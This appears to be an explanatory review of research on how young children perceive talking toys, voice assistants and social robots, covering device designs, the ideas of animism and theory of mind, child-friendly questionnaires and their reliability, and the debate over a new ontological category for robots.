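# Smart Toys and Children's Perceptions of AI: What the Research Shows about Trust, Personhood and Understanding

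## Talking toys, voice assistants and the question they raise

A smart toy uses software to sense, respond or talk, often through an internet connection. Many children also talk to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri, which are general-purpose devices or programs that people operate by speech. Since about 2017, researchers in psychology, education and computer science have studied what children aged roughly 3 to 11 think these toys and assistants are. They draw some of their comparisons from social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression.

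Children often ask a device about itself. At a playtest at the MIT Media Lab, Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017), in *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, observed a six-year-old girl asking several devices "Is it OK if I eat you?" Other children asked "What are you?" and "Do you have a phone inside you?" Druga and Williams recalled in *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys* that some wanted to know whether a device had arms or a boyfriend. In October 2025, eight children at the University of Washington tried a newer kind of toy and asked it similar questions. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked for its name, birthday and phone number. One girl was disappointed that it had no number, because it could have used one to call the children.

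Some of these questions would suit a new classmate and others a gadget, and the same child may ask both kinds within minutes. This raises the question of what the child thinks is answering. Adults care about this largely because they assume that a child who sees the device as a person will trust it and grow attached to it. That assumption may be right, and researchers can test it.

### The devices

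The devices in these studies differ most in where their words come from. The oldest group consists of toys with recorded lines or narrow scripts. Hello Barbie, which Mattel developed with the San Francisco company ToyTalk, went on sale in late 2015 for $74.99. The doll was for children aged six and up and had some 8,000 lines of dialogue, according to TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled ‘Hello Barbie’ records conversations with kids*. CogniToys Dino, a talking dinosaur, offered games, stories and jokes, and passed other questions to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Dino fits this group only partly, since a child could ask it anything, but it fell back on stock phrases when it had no answer. McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Toys that Listen*, gave both toys to nine children aged 6 to 10, and every child noticed when a toy got stuck in a loop. Another talking doll, My Friend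 Cayla, left the German market in February 2017 because its Bluetooth connection made it vulnerable to hacking.

This section also covers two robots, although neither holds a conversation. AIBO is Sony's robot dog. Cozmo, from the company Anki, is a small wheeled robot with a lift, a garbled voice and eyes made of lights. Its software uses camera images, distances and commands from a phone app. It can't understand speech, but children at the MIT playtest tried to talk to it anyway.

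Most children meet voice assistants in a smart speaker, a plain cylinder with a ring of lights that plays music, tells jokes and searches the internet. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how voice assistants differ from toys and robots. A robot dog appears self-contained because it senses its surroundings and seems to process them inside its own body. Alexa appears to be in the kitchen, the car and a parent's phone all at once, and to draw on sources far outside any of them. Toys usually have eyes or limbs and appeal to children of a certain age, whereas smart speakers have no such age limit. Children also seldom see adults talking to toys in earnest, but they may see a parent speak to Alexa every day and might reasonably conclude that it is a serious conversation partner.

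This argument is about what children probably experience, and their behavior does not always fit it. When one speaker failed to answer at the MIT playtest, a child suggested to "ask the other Alexa", as if the speakers were two individuals who might know different things.

Generative AI toys are the newest group. They compose their speech on the spot with a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company Curio sells three, all soft toys: Grok (not the chatbot of the same name), which it markets as a fearless rocket; Grem, a warm-hearted storyteller; and Gabbo, a robot companion. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have studied Gabbo with young children. Dangol and colleagues point out that the three toys have different characters but share the same core software. Curio and its competitors advertise such toys as "screen-free" companions that hold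 open-ended conversations and remember earlier chats.

The market for AI toys is young and growing. NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (July 2026) described a wave of startups putting chatbots into dolls, action figures and robots. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four chatbot toys for its 2025 safety report and seven for the 2026 edition. SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* cited the group's count of over 1,500 AI toy companies operating in China. Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, recommended that children under 5 not have these toys and that parents of children from 6 to 13 use "extreme caution". Nearly all the children whom researchers have studied fall into those two age groups.

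### From a child's sentence to the reply

Oren Jacob, then the head of ToyTalk, explained how Hello Barbie worked in an interview for DW's *Barbie's digital makeover sparks concerns* (2015). The child presses the doll's belt buckle, which turns on a microphone, and says something like "Hi Barbie, how are you?" The doll sends the sound over the home Wi-Fi to ToyTalk's servers, where software transcribes the speech and tries to work out its meaning. The software then chooses a line that writers composed and an actor recorded in advance, and the servers stream the recording to the doll's speaker.

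The doll could also refer to things a child had told it earlier. Jacob compared this to a mobile game that stores the player's level. The system kept a few facts, such as a favourite colour or a holiday destination, and the writers scripted lines that used them, just as they scripted the jokes.

Anyone who wants to know what a doll of this kind might say can read its whole script, which for Hello Barbie ran to more than 260 pages. The software may still mishear the child or pick a line that does not fit, and the doll may keep returning to a subject the child wants to drop, which frustrated many of the children McReynolds and colleagues observed. But the doll can say only sentences that someone at the company has approved. Jacob contrasted this with the voice assistants of the time, such as Siri, which searched the open web and read out an answer in a synthetic voice.

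A toy with a language model also starts by turning speech into text, but the model then writes a reply instead of choosing from a list of lines. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *If My Toy Could Talk*, using a system they built for 76 children aged 7 to 9. The system happens to share its name, ToyTalk, with the company behind Hello Barbie. The children wrote down what their toy's job was, what it was like and how it should behave. At every turn, the system gave the model this description and the conversation so far, and the model wrote the next reply, which a synthetic voice read aloud.

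A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which. It uses all the text so far to calculate how probable each possible next piece is, the software picks one, and the calculation repeats with that piece added. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question asked twice can get different answers.

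The character description influences this process but does not fully determine the result. Xiao and colleagues explain that the model may add traits nobody specified, interpret an instruction in an unexpected way, or lose a trait the child expected to last. In the University of Washington sessions, when a child asked Grok for its birthday, the toy answered August 28 and proposed a rocket party. An outside observer cannot tell whether somebody at Curio chose that date or the model generated it during the conversation. With Hello Barbie, a writer would always have decided the answer to such a question.

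A toy's replies also become harder to predict as a conversation grows, because the model bases each reply on the earlier exchanges. Makers add safety filters, but a filter that works in the first minutes may fail later. U.S. PIRG Education Fund found this problem in two of the seven toys in its 2026 tests, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of them, a $120 stuffed panda, gave the testers a ten-point list of places in a house to look for knives. The testers were adults looking for failures, so the result shows what such a toy can say, but much less about what it usually says to a child.

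The two designs also differ less clearly in practice than in theory. Curio's toys converse freely, yet they switched off only at the exact phrase "go to sleep", and children who said "go to bed" could not turn them off. Dangol and colleagues also saw the toys lose track of the conversation and return to a stock question about what the child would like to do. A child with a generative toy has to make sense of both improvised speech and rigid commands in the same object.

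Most of the research is older than generative AI toys. Dangol and colleagues note in their review that much of the work on children and responsive devices concerns systems with constrained conversation and fairly predictable behaviour. A seven-year-old's conclusions about Hello Barbie in 2016 were about a doll with a fixed script, and they may not apply to Gabbo. Companies have also recently begun to put language models into voice assistants, so a child who questions a smart speaker in 2026 may be using quite different software from a child in 2017, even if the product has the same name. Findings should therefore be reported with the date of the study and the device used.

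### Ideas the research inherited

Researchers were asking children what is alive long before toys could talk. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1926), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about the sun, the wind, bicycles and other everyday things. Many of the younger ones said that such things were alive, or that they knew and felt what they were doing. Piaget used the term animism for this tendency to treat non-living things as alive or conscious, and he thought that children outgrew it in stages. At first anything active or useful may count as alive, then only things that move, then only things that move by themselves, which rules out a bicycle once the child realises that it needs a rider. In the end only animals and plants count. The role of movement is the important point for later research.

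Computers do not fit this scheme, because they stay still yet seem to think. In *The Second Self* (1984), the American sociologist Sherry Turkle described how children responded to early computers and electronic games. The children still argued about whether the machines were alive, but their arguments were about psychology, such as whether a game knew what it was doing or could cheat. Turkle saw computers as objects that children use to investigate "matter, life, and mind", a phrase that Druga and colleagues applied to the devices of 2017. On this view, a child who asks a smart speaker whether it has a phone inside is doing a little philosophy, and the device gives the child a reason to revise old ideas about what thinking is.

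Turkle has since become one of the sharpest critics of humanlike technology. As Festerling and Siraj summarise her later position, such devices appeal to human vulnerabilities more than to human needs, and children who form bonds with voice assistants risk forgetting what it means to be human. In her early work, Turkle described what children do with a puzzling object. Her later work is about whether adults should give them one, a question that evidence about children's behaviour does not settle.

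Most current studies use the term anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It overlaps with animism but differs from it, since a child may think that a robot dog is alive in the way a dog is without thinking it at all human. Young children often treat a toy as a person in pretend play while fully aware that they are pretending, so neither idea should suggest that they are simply confused. Festerling and Siraj warn against reducing children's anthropomorphism to a naive mistake. Researchers can find it hard to interpret what children do, because a child who offers food to a smart speaker may believe that it eats, may be playing, or may be trying to find out whether it eats.

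The last inherited idea is theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs, wishes and feelings of their own. Psychologists usually test it with a story about a false belief. A girl puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the toy to a box. The child is then asked where the girl will look when she comes back. A child with a developed theory of mind says the basket, because the girl does not know the toy was moved. Younger children tend to say the box, where the toy is. Druga and colleagues cite an analysis of 178 false-belief studies, which found that across cultures this understanding usually develops between the ages of 3 and 5.

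The youngest participants in smart-toy studies are partway through developing theory of mind. When a researcher asks a three-year-old whether Alexa knows something, the child is still working out what it means for a person to know something, so a "yes" probably means less than it would from a nine-year-old. Theory of mind lets children reason about minds, but it is not enough for them to work out which things have minds.

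### Personhood, trust and understanding

In everyday talk about children and AI, people mix up three questions. Personhood concerns what the device is, including whether it is alive, whether it thinks and feels, and whether it has moral standing, which means that someone could wrong it for its own sake. Trust concerns whether to rely on the device by believing its answers, following its suggestions or telling it something private. Understanding concerns how the device works, such as where its answers come from, whether it stores what the child says and who else can listen.

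Whether a child trusts a toy, sees it as a person and understands how it works are separate questions. Adults rely on calculators without thinking of them as people, and they know plenty of people whose directions they would not follow. Children's trust, too, can differ from what they believe or understand about a toy. One boy in the study by McReynolds and colleagues understood that the toy could remember what he said to it, but he was still willing to tell it a secret. The researchers took this as a sign that his idea of the toy was inconsistent. It might equally mean that he knew the toy could remember and did not see why that should matter for secrets.

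The questions do affect one another, though. After testing a Curio toy on arithmetic, a boy at the University of Washington remarked that "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". The toy's correct answer gave him a reason to rely on it for sums, but a cuddly toy did not seem to him like something that should know them. Asking him only "Do you like talking to it?" would not have revealed this. Druga and colleagues had already asked children separately about trust, intelligence and identity in 2017. Researchers need separate answers to tell whether children who see a device as a person also believe what it says.

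## How researchers measure what children think

Researchers have to ask children questions to find out whether those who see a device as a person also trust it, but questionnaires for four-year-olds are hard to write. Most four-year-olds cannot read, so an adult has to read every question aloud. In *Assessing Children’s Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) note that many existing questionnaires require more reading ability, comprehension and attention than most children aged 4 to 6 have.

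Some children do not know the words in a question, even when an adult reads it aloud. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal asked children whether they would be friends with a robot that had special needs, and some did not know what special needs were. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about three devices and had to explain the word "programmed" to 16 of them. Thirteen of the 16 said that a device could choose to go against its programming, compared with about half of the other children. The researchers took age into account, so either the explanation or the children's initial confusion probably affected their answers.

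Children may also understand familiar words differently from adults. An adult who asks whether a robot vacuum cleaner did something "on purpose" is asking about its intentions, but a child may think the question is about what the machine is for. In that sense, a vacuum cleaner does clean on purpose. Flanagan and colleagues therefore also asked whether the device had to do what it did or could have chosen otherwise.

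Young children's habits also distort their answers. Preschoolers tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, especially ones they do not understand. When they answer by pointing to a row of faces from sad to happy, they often choose one end and ignore the faces in between. Many also want to please the adult, and a smiling face looks like the right answer. For this reason, van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, used bars of increasing height instead of faces. They avoided negative statements, which younger children find hard to rate. They also avoided words such as "a bit", because a child who thinks of the robot as a complete friend has no good way to rate the statement that it feels a bit like one.

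Longer questionnaires usually give steadier scores, but small children lose interest in them.

### The Monster game

Druga and colleagues ran into most of these problems at their 2017 playtest. Of the 26 participants, 12 were aged 3 or 4 and 14 were between 6 and 10. The researchers set up a station for each of four devices: Alexa in an Echo Dot speaker, Google Home, the robot Cozmo, and Julie, a tablet chatbot that children could type or talk to. The children went round the stations in small groups. They played with one device for 15 minutes, answered a questionnaire about it, and then did the same with a second device, so no child rated all four. The researchers also interviewed five children. Four of the 26 did not finish because they lost focus.

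The questionnaire was a game with ten items. In each item, two monsters held different beliefs about the device, such as that it is smart or that it is not, and the child put a sticker nearer the monster they agreed with. Druga and colleagues borrowed the format from an earlier robot study to keep the younger children interested. It also counters children's tendency to say yes, because they have to choose between two opinions, though a child might still choose a monster for its looks.

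The researchers who ran the playtest adapted their questions from Godspeed, a questionnaire that the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Researchers use it with adults and older children to measure how humanlike, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. People rate the robot between pairs of opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike" or "unfriendly" and "friendly". The playtest used a spoken version of these pairs, in which two monsters disagree. Godspeed has no scale for trust, but the playtest also asked whether the devices told the truth.

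Most of the children thought the devices were friendly and truthful. Druga and colleagues chart these results without exact figures, but they give percentages for intelligence. The table below shows each percentage with the smallest number of children that could produce it.

| "Is it smarter than me?" | Alexa | Google Home | Cozmo | Julie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–4: smarter | 20% (1 of 5) | 0% | 40% (2 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |
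| Ages 3–4: neutral | 20% (1 of 5) | 100% | 0% | 40% (2 of 5) |
| Ages 3–4: not as smart | 60% (3 of 5) | 0% | 60% (3 of 5) | 0% |
| Ages 6–10: smarter | 100% | 43% (3 of 7) | 20% (1 of 5) | no data |
| Ages 6–10: neutral | 0% | 57% (4 of 7) | 40% (2 of 5) | no data |
| Ages 6–10: not as smart | 0% | 0% | 40% (2 of 5) | no data |

Most of these counts fit the group size of roughly four or five children. The older children's figures for Google Home are only possible with at least seven children, so they probably combine more than one group. Where every child gave the same answer, the percentage would be the same for any number of children. The older children have no result for Julie because the researchers collected only one session of data with it, and the group was restless afterwards.

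With five children in a group, one child moving a sticker changes the result by 20 percentage points. The striking contrast between the age groups on Alexa may come from about ten children. The three- and four-year-olds also had difficulty talking with the voice devices, so a child who rated Alexa as less smart may have been reacting to a conversation that went badly.

The interviews help to explain the stickers. Some children judged a device's intelligence by what it knew and its feelings by how it behaved towards them. Violet, aged seven, asked the devices about sloths, a subject she knew well. Google Home answered her and Alexa did not, so she judged Google "a little bit smarter". Mia, aged nine and a half, also asked questions she already knew the answers to, but she preferred Julie because it seemed to understand her and "had more feelings". Two boys, Gary and Larry, liked Cozmo best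 because it could move, and they thought it had feelings because its eyes could look confused, angry or happy.

Druga and colleagues call their study an initial exploration and its findings preliminary. Later researchers have sometimes cited it for broader claims. Flanagan and colleagues, for example, cite it and another study as evidence that children aged 3 to 10 generally believe voice assistants are smart and friendly. That claim fits the older children at the playtest better than the younger ones, most of whom thought Alexa was less smart than they were.

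### Yes or no, and then how much

Researchers can also make a question easier by splitting it in two. The researcher first asks, for example, "Does a computer think for itself?", and the child holds up a card with a thumb up or a thumb down. If the answer is yes, the researcher asks how much, and the child points to one of three bars labelled "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot". A no scores 0, and the bars score 1, 2 and 3.

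The psychologists Rachel Severson and Kristi Lemm used this format in the child form of the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ-CF, 2016), which measures how readily a child anthropomorphises. In pilot tests, younger children had understood the format better. HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF* (2025), from an online catalogue of scales for research on people and robots, lists all twelve items. Four are about technology (a car, a TV, a robot and a computer), four about nature and four about animals. Each set has one item on whether the thing or animal does things on purpose, one on whether it has feelings, one on whether it knows what it is and one on whether it thinks for itself.

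Suppose a five-year-old says a robot knows what it is "a medium amount" (2), a computer thinks for itself "a lot" (3) and the wind does things on purpose "a little bit" (1). She says no (0) to the other five questions about technology and nature, so her score for those eight items is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75. If she also says that a cheetah has feelings "a lot" (3) and a bug thinks for itself "a medium amount" (2), but says no about the turtle and the lizard, her animal score is 5 divided by 4, or 1.25.

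This imaginary girl's score of 0.75 is very close to the average for five-year-olds on technology and nature in one study. *Imagining Others' Minds* (Severson and Woodard, 2018) tested 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9, and the five-year-olds averaged 0.76 for technology and nature and 1.26 for animals. But a child who answers "a little bit" to six of the eight questions and no to the other two also gets 0.75, and that child may only have a mild habit of saying yes, while the girl has firm views about two machines. The two-step format makes the questions easier but doesn't remove that habit.

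Severson and Lemm tested the IDAQ-CF mostly on adults. They gave it to 304 adults alongside the original adult version, then to 350 more, and finally to the same 90 children whose results Severson and Woodard report. The questionnaire has a perfect mark on the HRI Scale Database's thirteen-point checklist for scale development, but the database notes very little discussion of how the adult items were reworded. A perfect mark also doesn't guarantee that a five-year-old understands every question. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, which presents a newer questionnaire, criticizes some IDAQ-CF questions as possibly still too complex for children, including "Does the ocean know what it is?" Severson and Woodard (2019) have used the IDAQ-CF with children as young as three.

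None of the items on the IDAQ-CF mentions a talking toy or a voice assistant. The questionnaire measures a general tendency, so a child could score high and still think the kitchen speaker is only a machine.

### Finding groups among the answers

Researchers usually study children's views of a particular device by asking about a list of features. Flanagan and colleagues showed children short videos of three devices: Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. After each video, they used the two-step format to ask whether the device could think, feel pain, get scared, know good from bad and so on. For the moral items, they asked whether it was "okay or not okay" to hit the device or yell at it, and if not, how bad it was. They also showed pictures of a person and a computer and asked which one the device was more like, and by how much.

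To make sense of so many answers, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together. For example, if children who say a device gets scared also tend to say it feels pain, whatever they say about thinking, then the answers about fear and pain probably have something in common. The method searches all the answers at once for such groups, which are called factors. Each question gets a number for each factor, called a loading, that shows how closely its answers follow that factor. A loading near 0 means they hardly follow it, and one near 1 means they follow it very closely.

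Flanagan and colleagues found that the questions fell into three groups, which they named Experience, Mind and Moral Treatment. With the three devices combined, the question about getting scared loaded 0.77 on Experience and 0.32 on Mind, and the question about thinking loaded 0.15 on Experience and 0.66 on Mind. Saying that it was not okay to hit the device loaded 0.73 on Moral Treatment and less than 0.2 on the other two groups. A child's Mind score for a device is the average of the child's answers to the questions in the Mind group.

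Some items did not fit neatly into one factor. "Having feelings" loaded substantially on both Experience (0.59) and Mind (0.49), and for Alexa alone it belonged with Mind. "Getting hurt" fitted none of the factors well, perhaps because a machine can get hurt in the sense of breaking. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

The groups also depend on who answers and what the researchers ask. Flanagan and colleagues describe earlier work by Weisman and colleagues (2017), who found groups they called Body, Heart and Mind. Having thoughts belonged to Heart, along with feeling happy and knowing right from wrong, while Mind covered abilities such as seeing and remembering. A "mind" score can therefore measure different things in different studies.

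### Closeness, trust and support

The IDAQ-CF and the feature lists mainly measure what children think a thing is. To study the relationship between a child and a robot, van Straten and colleagues wrote three short scales. The closeness scale has five items, such as "Nao feels like a friend to me". The trust scale has four, including "I feel that Nao can keep one of my secrets". The perceived social support scale also has four, all about what the robot would do if the child were in trouble, such as "Nao would stand up for me". The child rates each statement from "does not apply at all" (1) to "applies completely" (5).

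They tested the scales with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. Each child talked and played a guessing game with Nao for about eight minutes while an experimenter operated the robot. In another room, an interviewer then read out 75 closed and 11 open questions in about 15 minutes. The scales were part of a larger project. *Children and social robots* (de Jong, van Straten and colleagues, 2018) describes a questionnaire for that project covering 17 variables.

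Van Straten and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide in advance which items should go together and then check whether the answers fit that plan. The answers fitted well, although the researchers call the combined test of all three scales preliminary because the sample was small. The three scales also correlated strongly, at 0.73 between closeness and trust and 0.77 between closeness and support, so children who felt close to the robot usually trusted it as well.

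Most children gave very high ratings after a single eight-minute meeting. The averages out of 5 were 4.14 for closeness, 4.32 for support and 4.60 for trust. Ratings this high make it hard to tell one child from another or to detect a later increase. Politeness and the novelty of meeting a robot are more likely reasons for the high scores than a tendency to agree with everything. Every item on the three scales is positive, so a child who always agreed would get full marks. But in the same interview, the children averaged only 1.41 on items about being afraid of Nao, so they were willing to disagree.

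This scale measures whether children trust the robot as they would a friend, to be honest and keep a secret. It has no item about whether the robot's answers are correct. Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues (2023) measured that more directly in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* by having participants complete the sentence "Conversational agents say things that are..." on a five-point scale from "Always Right" to "Always Wrong". The children in their workshops were about 14 on average, older than those in most smart-toy studies. A nine-year-old might trust a toy with a secret and still check its arithmetic, so studies that use "trust" for both can seem to disagree when they do not. Van Straten and colleagues themselves suggest measuring trust in the technology separately.

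They hesitate to recommend their scales for younger children, because trust may be too abstract for them and closeness and trust matter less in their friendships.

### Circles, pictures and explanations

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have developed several measures for these younger children. In *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues (2018) tried four of them with 44 children aged 4 to 7, who met the storytelling robot Tega seven times.

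One method measures closeness with overlapping circles, an idea from research on adult relationships. The child sees seven pictures of two circles, which overlap more from one picture to the next, and points to the picture that best shows his or her relationship with the robot. Researchers repeat the question for a best friend, a parent, a pet or favourite toy, and a film villain the child dislikes. The comparisons show how close the child feels to the robot relative to the others. They also help catch misunderstandings, since a child who chooses almost complete overlap for the villain has probably misunderstood the task. Van Straten and colleagues object that the child's choice may also reflect trust, or a feeling of being similar to the robot.

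Kory Westlund and colleagues also wrote the Social-Relational Interview, in which children answer seven questions about how the robot feels, such as whether it would be sad if a child was mean to it and whether it really likes the child or is just pretending. An answer that treats the robot as a friend with feelings scores 2, "maybe" or "don't know" scores 1, and an answer that it would not mind scores 0. The interviewer then asks why, and the researchers can adjust the score based on the explanation. For example, a child might say that the robot would not be sad without friends because it was happy playing by itself, which still implies that the robot has feelings. Two children said that the robot Tega would not help someone because it had no legs, but when the interviewer asked further, they decided that it would help if it did not have to move.

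Children in this interview were divided on the question about sharing secrets, although the average alone could suggest that they were unsure. After the first session, the average was 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was also 1.00, which is possible only if nearly every child gave one of the two definite answers, in about equal numbers. The children may have understood the question differently, since sharing a secret can mean confiding in a friend or giving away what a friend has confided. They gave moral reasons more often for this question than for any other.

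The Picture Sorting Task from Kory-Westlund and Breazeal needs almost no language. The child arranges eight pictures along a line with a woman at one end and a table at the other. The pictures show a baby, a cat, a frog, a teddy bear, a computer, a robot arm, a film robot and the robot the child has met. In a first study with 86 children aged 3 to 8, most put the baby near the woman and the computer near the table. The children evidently understood the task, but when the researchers asked a few of them for their reasons, they shrugged or said "I don't know".

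A child who places the robot in the middle of the line may see it as something in between, or may be guessing. In a second study, with 49 children aged 4 to 7, Tega's average position was close to the middle, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 places before most of the sessions. Random sorting would give about 2.3, so the children agreed about the robot only slightly more than they would have by chance. They agreed rather more about the baby, which had a standard deviation of 1.7.

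### How steady the scores are

Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items in a scale belong together. It is close to 1 if children who score high on one item also score high on the others, and close to 0 if the answers are unrelated. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable. The table also includes Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's Social Acceptance Questionnaire, which they adapted from a scale about accepting classmates with disabilities. Children answer it by pointing to one of three smiley faces.

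| Scale | Sample item | Ages tested | Items | Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAQ-CF, technology and nature | "Does a tree think for itself?" | 5, 7 and 9 | 8 | 0.85 | Severson and Woodard |
| IDAQ-CF, animals | "Does a turtle do things on purpose?" | 5, 7 and 9 | 4 | 0.71 | Severson and Woodard |
| Closeness | "Nao and I are a good match" | 7–11 | 5 | 0.84 | van Straten and colleagues |
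| Trust | "I feel that Nao is honest" | 7–11 | 4 | 0.86 | van Straten and colleagues |
| Perceived social support | "If I were in trouble Nao would cheer me up" | 7–11 | 4 | 0.71 | van Straten and colleagues |
| Social acceptance of a robot, full version | Being good friends with a robot that can't see | 3–8 | 4 | 0.86 | Kory-Westlund and Breazeal |
| Social acceptance of a robot, short version | Being good friends with a robot that can't hear well | 4–7 | 2 | 0.77, later 0.42 | Kory-Westlund and Breazeal |

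Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for the circles, because children give only one answer for each relationship. Kory Westlund and colleagues describe the reliability of their measures as reasonably high. Druga and colleagues report no reliability figure for the Monster game.

The last two rows show the effect of shortening a scale to save time. With two questions, alpha was 0.77 before the children met the robot and 0.42 after seven sessions. The correlation between the children's scores on the two occasions was only 0.20. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal had expected a low correlation, since children may change their opinion of a robot as they get to know it. But such a short and inconsistent scale would give unstable scores even if no child had changed their mind. The researchers recommend using all four questions.

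A high alpha does not prove that children understood the questions. The four items on social acceptance are very similar, and a child who did not know what a disability was could have pointed to the same face each time, which would have raised alpha.

### Talking, drawing and watching

Questionnaires make it easy to compare many children, but adults choose the possible answers in advance. In an interview, a child can give an answer nobody expected, such as that a robot cannot help because it has no legs. However, interviews favour children who talk easily, and researchers have to interpret what they say. In the study by Kory Westlund and colleagues, about 30 of the 44 children explained their answer to a typical question. Some researchers use a puppet to make the conversation more natural, because a puppet can plausibly ask a child to teach it what a robot is like, while an adult who already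 knows has no good reason to ask. Kory Westlund and colleagues had a puppet ask about both the robot and the child's best friend to compare the two descriptions.

Drawing suits children who know more than they can put into words. A child can draw wires, a brain or a tiny person inside a speaker without knowing what to call the parts. A smiling face on the speaker is harder to interpret, because children also draw smiling faces on the sun. Comic completion, which Dangol and colleagues used at the University of Washington, makes drawings easier to interpret by giving the child a story to finish.

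Researchers can also watch what children do. In one task by Kory Westlund and colleagues, the robot Tega tells the child that it is afraid of messing up and once forgot the words of a song. It then asks what the child is not so good at, and the researchers measure how much the child reveals. *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* reports on 147 children aged 5 to 12 who played a bargaining game with a robot and with another child. In this kind of game, one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. The children treated offers from the robot and from the other child similarly. They also completed a survey about closeness, trust and support, so the researchers had both behavior and survey answers from the same children.

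Observing behaviour does not depend on a child's vocabulary, but behaviour often has several explanations, as when a child offers food to a smart speaker. Van Straten and colleagues report that studies combining questionnaires with observation frequently get inconsistent results, and a study of the talking doll My Friend Cayla did too. Van Straten and colleagues recommend combining several methods. They do not conclude that behaviour is the more accurate measure, because researchers interpret the same behaviour in different ways.

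### What a score can and cannot show

Scores are most useful for comparisons. A child who says yes too readily will score higher on everything, but the differences between that child's scores may still be meaningful. Severson and Woodard used the same cards and bars with the same children and found an average of 1.53 for animals and 0.59 for technology and nature. A general habit of saying yes cannot explain a gap that large. The 0.59 is much harder to interpret on its own, because nobody knows how much of it comes from that habit.

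Experiments use comparisons in the same way. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 children aged 8 and 9 met the robot Nao. In one condition, they learned that it lacks human psychological capacities. These children saw Nao as less humanlike and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it. Closeness and trust had been correlated in the earlier test of the scales, but here one could change without the other, which a single "relationship" score would have hidden.

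Scores are much weaker evidence of whether children mean what they say. Severson and Woodard also asked children about pretend play, and those with an invisible friend attributed more inner life to technology and nature than those whose imaginary companion was a toy. Only 19 children had an invisible friend, so the result needs repeating. It may mean that imaginative children believe more things have minds, or that they are quicker to treat the question as a game. Severson and Woodard argue that children can be quite serious when they say that an object thinks or feels, but a child who is playing along can give the same high score as one who believes it.

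A high score for anthropomorphism does not show that a child trusts the device, either. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, who developed the adult IDAQ, report in *Who Sees Human?* (2010) that adults with higher scores trust nonhuman agents more and show more moral concern for them, but the same may not be true of children.

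## Alive, machine or something in between

Being alive and having a mind are different properties. Living things take in food or water, grow and eventually die, while things with minds think, feel, want or perceive. A plant is alive but has no thoughts, and a child may call Alexa clever while denying that it grows. In *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues use "animism error" for attributing both biological and psychological properties to a robot, and "agentic animism" for attributing only psychological ones. Of the three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults they tested, the three-year-olds made animism errors.

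### The case for a new category

An ontological category is a basic kind of thing, such as a living being or an artefact. Categories save children a lot of learning. A child who hears that an unfamiliar creature is an animal can assume that it eats and grows. A machine that moves around by itself or answers questions is harder to place, and in 2004 the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues suggested that such machines may be neither living beings nor artefacts. They later named this idea in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011).

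Children attribute some properties of living things to lifelike machines but not others. Some people argue that children are therefore forming a third category, alongside living things and machines. They say that children mean what they say about these machines and keep saying it as they get older, whereas confusion between the two familiar categories should clear up as children learn more. They also expect children who grow up with lifelike machines to see them differently than earlier generations did.

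In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues compare the new category to the colour orange. People don't ask whether an orange object is red or yellow, but they can pick out the red lettuce from the green in a tossed salad. In their view, people experience a robot dog as a single new thing, like the colour, and not as a mixture of living and non-living parts. This is hard to test because researchers mostly ask about one property at a time. A child who says that a robot thinks but does not eat could see it as either a single new thing or a mixture.

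The opposing view is that mixed answers are immature, and that children will settle on "machine" once they understand how the device works. Weisman (2022) makes a different objection in *Extraordinary entities*, doubting that the line between animate and inanimate was ever sharp, since plants, germs and spirits straddled it long before robots did. Young children are known to find plants hard to classify, yet nobody concludes that plants are causing a historic change in human thought.

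Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if*, list the evidence that the hypothesis would need. Children's answers would have to cut across the old categories, reflect real beliefs, and persist as the children grow up. Children might also credit a robot with an ability that serves the same function as a human one but works differently, much as a fish breathes with gills instead of lungs. Finally, answers should differ between generations.

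### Which properties children grant

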